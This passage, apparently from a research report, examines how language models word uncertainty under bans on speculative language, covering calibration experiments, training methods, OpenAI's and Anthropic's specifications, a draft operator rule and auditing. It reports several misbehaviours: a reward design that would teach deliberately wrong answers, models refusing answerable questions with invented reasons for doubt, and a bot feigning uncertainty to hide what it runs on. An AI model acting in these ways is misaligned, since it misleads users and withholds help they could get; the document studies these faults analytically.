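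Finally, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. As a check, they also ran the questions with an instruction to use those phrases.

| Model | Calibration error: original | Phrases suppressed | Phrases encouraged | Accuracy: original | Phrases suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 63% | 63% |
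| R1 Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62% | 25% |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 76% | 83% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 38% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27% | 50% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66% | 65% |

Suppression lowered the calibration error in seven of the nine models, which is evidence against the view that restricting a model's words necessarily makes its confidence less accurate.

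The improvement is less impressive for some models than it looks. R1 Llama's calibration error fell to the lowest in the table, but its accuracy also fell, to about what guessing would achieve on most of these questions. A model that guesses among four options with 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score, which also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved in five models and got worse in four.

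Encouraging the phrases lowered the calibration error in five models, when it should have raised it. Perhaps any instruction about wording made these models reason differently. The choice of phrases probably still mattered, since suppressing them gave a lower error than encouraging them in eight of the nine models.

The suppressed phrases were also mostly not hedges. For R1 Qwen, the single words most associated with high confidence were "looking", "yes" and "option". The paper's text lists "perhaps" among the expressions that raised confidence, but its table gives the word alone a strongly negative weight in both R1 models. Only some longer phrases containing it had positive weights. A typical house style would do nearly the reverse of this experiment, banning "perhaps" and allowing "yes", and would usually apply to the answer rather than the reasoning. The results refute the claim that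 suppressing language always harms calibration, but they provide little evidence about banning hedges.

### How training makes models overconfident

Many developers train models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* traced overconfidence to this process. When asked to indicate their confidence, versions of GPT-3 from before this training expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version after it expressed certainty more often.

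A public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train it, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. That gap is small, and some raters may have rejected a hedged answer because its content was worse. The reward model penalized uncertainty much more clearly, so training may have turned a slight preference against it among raters into a strong one.

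Raters also preferred plain statements to ones marked "I'm certain", and a ban on hedge words produces plain statements. Readers didn't treat these as neutral: in the same study, people relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. In a trivia game with feedback, people who saw five confidently wrong answers early on scored only 86% in later rounds, when the AI's expressions of confidence matched its accuracy, compared with 98% for people who had seen five needlessly hedged right answers.

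Raters' dislike of hedges can't be the whole explanation, because overconfidence also appears in answers that have no wording to hedge. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the probabilities that six models gave to the options A to D in multiple-choice questions. They compared each model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks text as coming from a user or an assistant. The table shows averages across the six models.

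| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| After tuning, without chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| After tuning, with chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning accounted for about five sixths of the increase in error and the chat format for the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called all of this later training "instruction tuning", so the experiment doesn't show which part of it increased the error.

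They also found that models were more confident in an answer labelled as their own than in the same answer labelled as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Relabelling the answer as the user's before asking improved calibration without any retraining. But the researchers asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. An operator who wants to try relabelling should first test it on answers the model would actually give.

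### Training models to word their doubt honestly

Three methods try to repair this, and each rewards something different. The first, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, teaches a model to choose hedges that match its internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built the training examples from the model's own answers:

1. Ask the model a question several times and take one of its answers.
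2. Split that answer into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim by comparing it with the other answers.
4. Attach the matching hedge, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% or "certain" for more than 90%.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer, and train the model to produce answers like it.

The method never uses the correct answers. The researchers scored each claim as 1 minus the gap between the confidence its wording conveyed and the model's internal confidence, then averaged the scores across levels of internal confidence. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. The language model OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its score was nearly as high on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

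Wording that accurately reflects a model's uncertainty isn't always useful. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director." This matched the model's uncertainty, but "I don't know" would have been a better answer.

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards does use the correct answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give each answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

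R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the reward that came from averaging over every confidence threshold: one point for being right, minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, and since p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

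The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it could backfire here. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The model would therefore learn to give deliberately wrong answers to hard questions. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

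Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer.

| Model | Accuracy on these questions | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
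| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model rewarded only for right answers, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100%, which suggests that it gave a confidence near 100% for almost every answer. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary training of this kind "actively hurts" calibration. That is true for unfamiliar questions, but calibration improved on the questions the model trained on, because its accuracy rose towards its already high confidence.

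The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions but left an error of about 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, so a bank or hospital would still need to check calibration on its own questions. The model gives its confidence as a number after the answer, so it could comply with a ban on hedge words and still express its uncertainty.

The third method rewards a model for judging its own faithfulness. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had the model write several answers to each question, with a confidence score for every sentence. The reward combined faithfulness, accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicted what share of its scores matched its internal confidence, as estimated from repeated answers. If it predicted a share P and the true share was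 G, its self-judgment scored

Z = 1 − (P − G)².

For answers with above-average faithfulness, the training multiplied the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. The model therefore learned most from faithful answers that it had judged correctly. A second model then turned the numerical scores into natural wording.

The next table compares results on ten sets of questions, using a revised faithfulness score that also runs from 0 to 1. *MetaFaith* refers to that paper's prompting method.

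| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompting | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same rewards without self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Metacognitive feedback, in numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Metacognitive feedback, in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

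Even with *MetaFaith* prompting, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so two small models conveyed their internal confidence better than much more capable ones. Liu and colleagues report that self-judgment improved results by up to 63%, but that figure comes from Qwen3 8B, where training without self-judgment had failed. The gain for Llama was about 9%. Llama's internal confidence was also a slightly worse predictor of its accuracy with self-judgment (Brier score 0.26) than without it (0.20).

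Because the wording comes last, an operator could ask for percentages instead of "probably" without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves the original model unchanged. Its system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong, finds hedges that convey the corrected confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit the system. A compliance filter built this way would add hedges to overconfident answers as well as remove needless ones.

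All three training methods used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems. The results show that models can learn honest wording, usually with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has shown that they keep using it when an operator tells them to stop hedging.

### Making a claim less specific

A model can also avoid overclaiming by giving a less specific answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, gives the example of a model whose uncertain guess for the largest American city is Los Angeles. The model could hedge ("Possibly Los Angeles"), abstain, or answer "a coastal city". The last answer is correct without a hedge, because New York, the largest city by population, and Sitka, Alaska, the largest by area, are both on the coast.

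Their method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples, then uses a language model to write a claim that describes the whole set. If the most common answer is 2020, for example, it would add 2019 before 2016. The researchers choose the share using questions with known answers, so that the error rate stays below a stated limit with high probability.

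When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model's first answer was Kyiv, and its next was a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine. Both were wrong, but the least specific answer, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", was right. On difficult factual questions, making answers less specific in this way produced far more accurate answers than having the model abstain when unsure, and an 8-billion-parameter model could use it to beat GPT-4o on accuracy.

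Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, which gave full credit to any relevant claim consistent with the truth, however vague. Jiang and colleagues measured informativeness separately and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose. Less specific wording is enough when every answer it covers would lead the reader to the same action. "A coastal city" is enough for someone choosing between a beach and a mountain holiday, but a nurse told to give "a low dose" of a drug still needs to know the amount.

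It can also become evasive. If a model is 60% sure the answer is Los Angeles, "a coastal city" leaves out relevant information, and the reader may not realise that the vagueness is due to doubt. "I can't confirm which city it is, but it is on the coast" would make the doubt clear.

### An experiment that would test a ban

None of these experiments gave a model the kind of ban on speculative language that regulated businesses use and compared its errors, refusals and calibration with those of a control. No published study appears to have done so. The comparison would be fairly simple to run with five versions of an operator's standing instructions.

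| Added instruction | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how the model hedges by default |
| "Use British spelling" | Shows the effect of adding any style rule |
| "Do not use 'may', 'might', 'could', 'probably' or similar words" | Tests a ban on words |
| "Do not speculate" | Tests an undefined rule |
| "Make only claims your evidence supports, and state how strong it is" | Tests a rule about evidence |

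Each version should run with and without a sentence naming "I don't know" as an acceptable reply, because that sentence alone can increase abstention. The questions should come from medicine, finance and law, have settled answers, and be hard enough for the model to be unsure. Some should come with documents that contain the answer, some with documents that don't, and some with no documents.

The experiment would need to be much larger than the student's, which had 300 answers per condition. If a ban turned every hedged answer in Sadi and colleagues' data into a flat one and changed nothing else, the share of flat answers that were wrong would rise from about 40% to 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need roughly 2,500 independent answers per condition.

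Researchers should record errors, refusals and calibration separately. The error rate would be wrong claims as a share of all questions, including any the model skipped. For refusals, researchers could use the two-pass method from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), asking each refused question again and telling the model to answer. If the model then consistently answered correctly, its refusal was probably evasive. For calibration, people who hadn't seen the model's instructions would read each answer and estimate the chance that it was right, and researchers would use those estimates to calculate a Brier score. Repeated sampling would show whether the wording still matched the model's internal confidence.

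Either of two results would support the hypothesis. If hedged claims became flat statements and gave readers a worse Brier score than the spelling rule did, that would be evidence of false confidence. If the model gave more refusals or generalities when it could have given the right answer, that would be evidence of evasiveness.

The hypothesis would fail for that model if readers' Brier scores and the number of useful right answers held steady or improved. Researchers could check the answers to see whether figures and sources had replaced the old hedges. They should decide in advance how small a change must be to count as steady, since a small study could miss real harm. If the word ban caused harm and the evidence rule didn't, the cause would be banning words rather than discouraging speculation.

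The same test should include a model trained to express its doubt well. Otherwise, if a ban does no harm to a model that hedges almost at random, businesses could take that as proof that a ban is safe for models that hedge well.

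## Specifications: how written rules for AI could separate speculation from stated uncertainty

Nobody has run that experiment, but AI models already have to interpret instructions such as "never speculate". How they should interpret them depends partly on the developer's specification, which sets out the operator instructions a model should follow and the duties to users that an operator can't cancel. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when an operator orders a model to sound certain whatever the evidence.

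### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to people's preferences.

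A specification can help by treating honesty about uncertainty as a value rather than a matter of style, because many people prefer firm answers. The model can give a percentage to a user who dislikes "perhaps", but it shouldn't hide its uncertainty to please her.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Both are sensible targets because either can misstate a model's confidence, but the notes include no measurements. In August, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Premises matter because questions sometimes contain speculation. If a manager asks a model why a sedative made a patient fall, any direct answer accepts that the sedative caused the fall, which may not have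 been established.

The October 2025 version of the Spec gave each rule a level of authority, which determined how these duties interacted with an operator's orders (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody outside OpenAI could override rules at the top two levels, "root" and "system". Below these were the levels for operators, which OpenAI calls developers, and then users. Some default rules had "user" authority, so an operator or user could cancel them, but only with an explicit instruction. Guidelines had the lowest authority, and context alone, such as the formal tone of a business, could override them.

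In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule. It covered both false statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. The model was to be forthright about its confidence and clarify uncertainty when needed. A separate section told models how to express uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, lists that section as only a guideline. An operator's house style could therefore change how a model expressed doubt without permitting it to mislead anyone.

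Two of OpenAI's examples show the difference. In one, an operator bans the word "delve" and a user asks whether the model can use it. The model should admit that it can't, because the operator's ban is not an instruction to lie about it. In the other, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. The model would break the rule by saying "I'm sure she'll forgive you" and follow it by admitting that it can't predict her response and offering general advice. The approved answer contains less speculation and less false confidence.

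In a third, more troubling example, an operator tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4 and to claim not to know if a user asks. OpenAI approved the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", but warned that misleading people might break its usage policies. This hedge is a lie, and a filter for false confidence would miss it because the reply feigns uncertainty.

OpenAI justified this latitude partly by trusting that operators who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". That reasoning works for restrictions customers notice, but a customer who receives a confident answer from a bank's assistant can't tell that the bank instructed it to leave out its uncertainty, so she has no reason to switch banks.

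In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the 2025 and 2026 versions and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". Explicit instructions can still override user-level rules. If "Do not lie" remains at that level, an operator can still order a model to sound surer than it is, subject to OpenAI's higher rules. Under the new version, models should consider how people might respond to consequences those people have overlooked, and should treat operators' instructions the same way. A model told "never speculate" should therefore consider what the operator was trying to prevent, but it shouldn't replace the instruction with its own policy.

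### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's document does, and Mowshowitz thinks this difference has grown. But its honesty rules are stricter than OpenAI's. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including through white lies or true statements arranged to give a false impression. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's few absolute rules, but Anthropic describes it as close to one.

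Claude should also be calibrated and open about its confidence. Anthropic counts needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious model, so Claude should avoid overstating its doubt as well as its confidence. Anthropic also discourages deliberate vagueness, but accepts that a model can decline to answer without being vague.

Operators can restrict Claude's topics, and Claude should generally follow an unusual restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. Claude should share relevant information by default, but a business reason can outweigh that. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. In Fred's position, Claude could decline to name the model it runs on but shouldn't deny being Claude.

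The table shows how four instructions would work under each document, using the more detailed 2025 wording for OpenAI.

| Operator's instruction | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| "Never speculate." | Leave out guesses, but report doubt about supported claims | The same |
| "Do not write 'may' or 'might'." | Express doubt another way, or decline to answer | The same |
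| "Do not discuss future returns." | Decline openly | Decline openly, even if Claude can't give the reason |
| "Sound certain even when you are not." | The model may comply unless a higher rule prevents it | Claude shouldn't comply |

Under either document, an instruction to "never speculate" limits which claims a model may make but does not remove its duty not to mislead. An operator who wanted false confidence from an OpenAI model would have to ask for it explicitly. This is a safeguard because few compliance departments would put such an instruction in writing.

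OpenAI argues that explicit instructions should take priority because OpenAI shouldn't decide what is good for everyone. Its *our approach to the model spec* argues that models should follow the chain of command even when some people dislike the result in a particular case. This is a good argument for letting operators choose topics and tone. It is a weaker argument for letting them make a model sound falsely confident, because the person misled is usually a user who never saw the instruction. Anthropic's approach seems better on this point.

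Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. Operators therefore have good reason to write a clearer instruction than "never speculate".

### Three ways to write the rule

An operator could ban certain words, ban claims without a basis, or permit uncertain claims that meet stated conditions. No one has compared these three approaches in an experiment, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about readers, companies and models.

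| | Word list | Basis rule | Conditional permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical wording | "Do not write 'may', 'might' or 'could'." | "Make no claim without evidence." | "Give an estimate only with its basis, your confidence and the reason for doubt." |
| Ease of checking | Easy | Hard | Hard, though software can check parts of it |
| Risk of false confidence | High | Moderate | Low if the model's confidence is reliable |
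| Risk of evasiveness | Moderate | High | Low if the model must admit when it can't answer |
| Risk of empty hedging | Moderate | Moderate | Low, but models may invent reasons for doubt |

A list of banned words is easy to apply and sometimes useful, since it can prompt a writer to give a figure instead. But a model can also comply by deleting "may" and keeping the claim, or by switching to "the data suggest".

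A basis rule, which requires some evidence for each claim, deals with speculation directly and would block many invented claims. However, it does not govern how firmly a model states the claims that meet this standard. A model could cite a small trial as evidence and write "The drug harms the liver". It could also write "The drug may affect some patients", which has a basis but gives readers almost no information. Leaving a claim out never breaks the rule, so a cautious model will leave out a lot, as American companies did with forecasts.

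Conditional permission takes the most work to write and check, and it makes answers longer. A patient with chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance" before any account of the evidence. The conditions should therefore apply only to uncertain claims that could affect what the reader does. Without that limit, the statements of basis would quickly become boilerplate.

### A draft rule

An operator could put this in a model's standing instructions:

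A written rule could prohibit speculation but let the AI give an estimate, inference or forecast that matters to the reader's decision. The AI would have to state its evidence or reasoning, use wording or a number that matches its confidence, and give the specific reason for any doubt, such as a missing test result. It would also have to separate what has happened from what might happen and what might explain it, and give the reader something they can use to decide or check. The rule would require the AI to state well-supported facts plainly, without extra warnings, and to say that it doesn't know when it has no basis for an answer. If another instruction prevented an honest answer, the AI would have to say that it can't answer here and, if possible, who can.

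(A filter for "may" and "might" would reject this rule.)

For some claims, the stated basis can be weak if the model discloses it. When asked who wrote a film, a model can answer and add, "I'm going from memory and haven't checked a source." When asked for a drug dose, a model without a source should respond "I don't know" or refer the reader to a pharmacist.

A model that matches its words to its confidence is faithful, but its confidence may still be inaccurate. An operator should test the model on a few hundred questions from its own field and check whether the answers it hedges are wrong more often than the ones it doesn't. If they aren't, people who rely on the hedges could reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. The operator would then do better to have the model answer from supplied documents and decline when they don't contain the answer.

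The third condition rules out "Results may vary" but allows "This estimate uses last year's prices, and the new ones come out on Friday", because the reader learns what is missing and when to look again. The fourth comes from court cases in which companies got into trouble for describing an existing problem as something that could happen. The fifth stops a model from giving a confidence interval to someone who has never seen one, or from saying "30% confidence" without explaining what has a 30% chance of being true.

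The final sentence matters most when rules conflict. A model under a word ban can usually give a number or a source. If it has neither, it should openly refuse rather than assert the claim or answer vaguely. The user then gets no answer, but she knows to ask someone else. OpenAI's 2025 ranking of outcomes likewise puts a good answer first, then a refusal, and then lies of omission and commission. A developer could further protect the final sentence by putting it at a level operators can't override.

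### The liver-enzyme finding

In the earlier example of a drug trial, a doctor could use the counts and the confidence interval as they stand. For a patient, the model could write:

> In a trial, 14 of 200 people on this drug and 7 of 200 on placebo had raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage. The trial was too small to tell whether the drug caused the difference. Your doctor can advise you on whether you need a blood test.

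The counts are facts about the trial, and the third sentence gives the specific reason for doubt. The patient also learns what to do next. The model shouldn't turn the result into "You have a 7% chance of liver trouble", which is a forecast about one person who may be older than the trial's patients or take other drugs. Raised enzymes also often don't mean lasting damage.

If the model has only a vague association between the drug and liver problems, it can't give figures. It could tell the patient that it recalls a possible link, that it hasn't confirmed it, and that the drug's leaflet or a pharmacist can answer the question. These hedges are useful because they tell the patient how uncertain the claim is and where to check it.

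### What a fund will return

A customer asks a bank's assistant what a share fund will return next year. Suppose that the fund's annual returns over the past 20 years averaged 6% after fees, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If next year's return comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, it should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average about 95% of the time:

6% ± 1.96 × 12% = −17.5% to 29.5%.

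A loss would be a result at least half a standard deviation below the average, which has a probability of about 31%. Where the rules allow projections, the assistant could write:

> Nobody can give you a reliable single figure for next year. The fund has returned an average of 6% a year after fees over the past 20 years, but returns have varied a lot. If next year is like those years, you have roughly a 3 in 10 chance of losing money. A very bad year could cost you 18% or more. The estimate will be wrong if markets behave differently than they did over that period.

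This is more useful than "Past performance does not guarantee future results" because it lets the customer work out whether she could afford an 18% loss. The general disclaimer would be equally true of a savings account and a casino. The model also shouldn't present 6% as a reliable long-run rate. With 20 years of data, the standard error of the average is 12/√20, or about 2.7 points, so the underlying average could plausibly be between about 1% and 11%.

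The estimate assumes that returns follow a bell curve, but real share returns include more extreme years than the curve predicts. An assistant with access to the fund's records should check the worst years before quoting 18%.

An American broker's AI assistant generally couldn't give this answer under FINRA's current ban, though the exception proposed in 2026 might allow it. If the ban applies, the assistant should tell the customer that it can't give projections here and offer the fund's past returns, fees and main risks. It shouldn't claim that no estimate exists if the broker has one. "Markets are unpredictable" would be true, but the customer would probably take it as the reason for the refusal, when the actual reason is a rule.

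### An incident report before the cause is known

A hospital asks a model to draft a report from a nurse's notes. At 2:10 a.m. the nurse found a patient on the floor beside her bed. There was water on the floor, the patient had taken a sedative at 10 p.m., and nobody saw her fall. A model that had to avoid "may" could write "The patient slipped on water", which would pass the filter and might be false. The draft rule leads to something like this:

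> At 2:10 a.m. a nurse found the patient on the floor beside her bed. The floor was wet. The patient had taken a sedative at 10 p.m. Nobody saw the fall, and its cause is unknown. The investigation needs to find out when the water was spilled, whether the patient's clothes or feet were wet, and how alert she was before the fall.

The first paragraph contains observations and an acknowledgement of what isn't known. The second presents two possible causes as things to check, so staff can act on them without anyone having blamed the water or the sedative. It also avoids ruling either cause out, since "The sedative played no part" would be as speculative as blaming the sedative, although it sounds more reassuring.

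The report doesn't rank the causes because the notes give no basis for it. If a blood test later showed an unusually high level of the sedative, the model could cite that result and call the drug the more likely cause.

Some hospitals want no inference in the incident report and leave a separate committee to determine the cause. The model can comply by moving the second paragraph to a note for the committee. It should still say in the report that the cause is under investigation, because people who read the report later won't see what the model told the nurse.

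### Whether anyone can check a rule that needs judgement

The draft rule is harder to apply than a word filter, which gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing and leaves a record that a compliance officer can show to a regulator. This is a serious objection to the rule, especially for a small firm. But a filter only checks whether answers comply with its word list, and compliance is a poor guide to whether they are honest. In Sadi and colleagues' study, about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a search for hedge words would have missed them.

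Software can check some of the draft's conditions, such as whether a cited document exists, whether a figure in the answer appears in it and whether a forecast includes a date. Developers also use tests for the parts that need judgement. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its Spec, including the default behaviours on honesty. *SpecEval* (2025) uses AI judges to assess whether models follow their own developers' specifications.

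AI judges also make mistakes, and some have favoured long, hedged answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers break the rule, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 18 bad answers and 49 good ones. Blocking all 67 would be a mistake because nearly three quarters of them are fine, but a person could review them in an afternoon and find 18 of the 20 violations.

The firm should also have someone review a random sample of answers to catch what the judge misses. If 1% of answers broke the rule, a sample of 300 would contain no violations only about 5% of the time. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, as long as the reviewers can recognise a violation. The firm can still use the word list to flag sentences for review rather than block them.

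Reviewers and judges need difficult examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A test set for the draft rule should include some answers that need a hedge removed and others on which two experts would disagree.

### Hedging to escape blame

Rules that allow hedging could bring back the heavily qualified prose that made people want to ban speculative language, especially if graders in training penalize confident errors severely but don't penalize an unnecessary "probably".

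The draft forbids needless hedges, meaning wording that is weaker than the model's confidence. An operator can enforce this rule by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers. If 95% of the answers marked "uncertain" are right, the model is hedging too much. In training, a Brier score automatically penalizes this underconfidence.

The requirement to give specific reasons is easier to evade. Almost every finding has a real limitation, so a model could cite one, such as a small sample, even if it isn't why the model is unsure. It could also invent a reason, as models did in one experiment when they called questions unanswerable even though they could often answer them. A reviewer can test a stated reason by asking whether the model's confidence or advice would change if the problem went away. If a larger sample would change neither, the sample size wasn't the reason for the model's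 doubt. This test takes time, so reviewers could reserve it for answers where a mistake would be serious.

### Liability

A firm's lawyers might accept all of this and still prefer that its assistant give no estimates, because a customer who loses money can quote an estimate in a complaint. Hospitals similarly worry that an injured patient's lawyer may obtain reports that mention possible causes. The American safe harbour for company forecasts would do little to reassure the firm's lawyers, since Congress wrote it for companies describing their own future, not for assistants answering customers' questions.

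Banning hedges doesn't solve this problem, because removing "usually" or "in most cases" increases the number of unconditional promises a firm might have to honour. An airline whose assistant repeated Copilot's mistake and promised every delayed passenger a full refund would be worse off than one whose assistant had listed the circumstances on which refunds depend.

The lawyers have a better case for restricting whole topics. A bank may reasonably decide that its assistant shouldn't discuss future returns, and the draft rule allows this as long as the assistant tells customers about the restriction. The bank loses some convenience and perhaps a few sales. But the rule doesn't allow the bank to let the assistant discuss returns while forbidding it to mention doubt.

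Firms will still have their assistants decline to answer too often if the law penalises only what the assistants tell people. A regulator could discourage this by treating documented estimates more leniently than unsupported ones, much as Rule 175 did for company forecasts, and by asking firms to report how often their assistants decline. Without such pressure, many firms would probably use the draft's last sentence far more than the rest.
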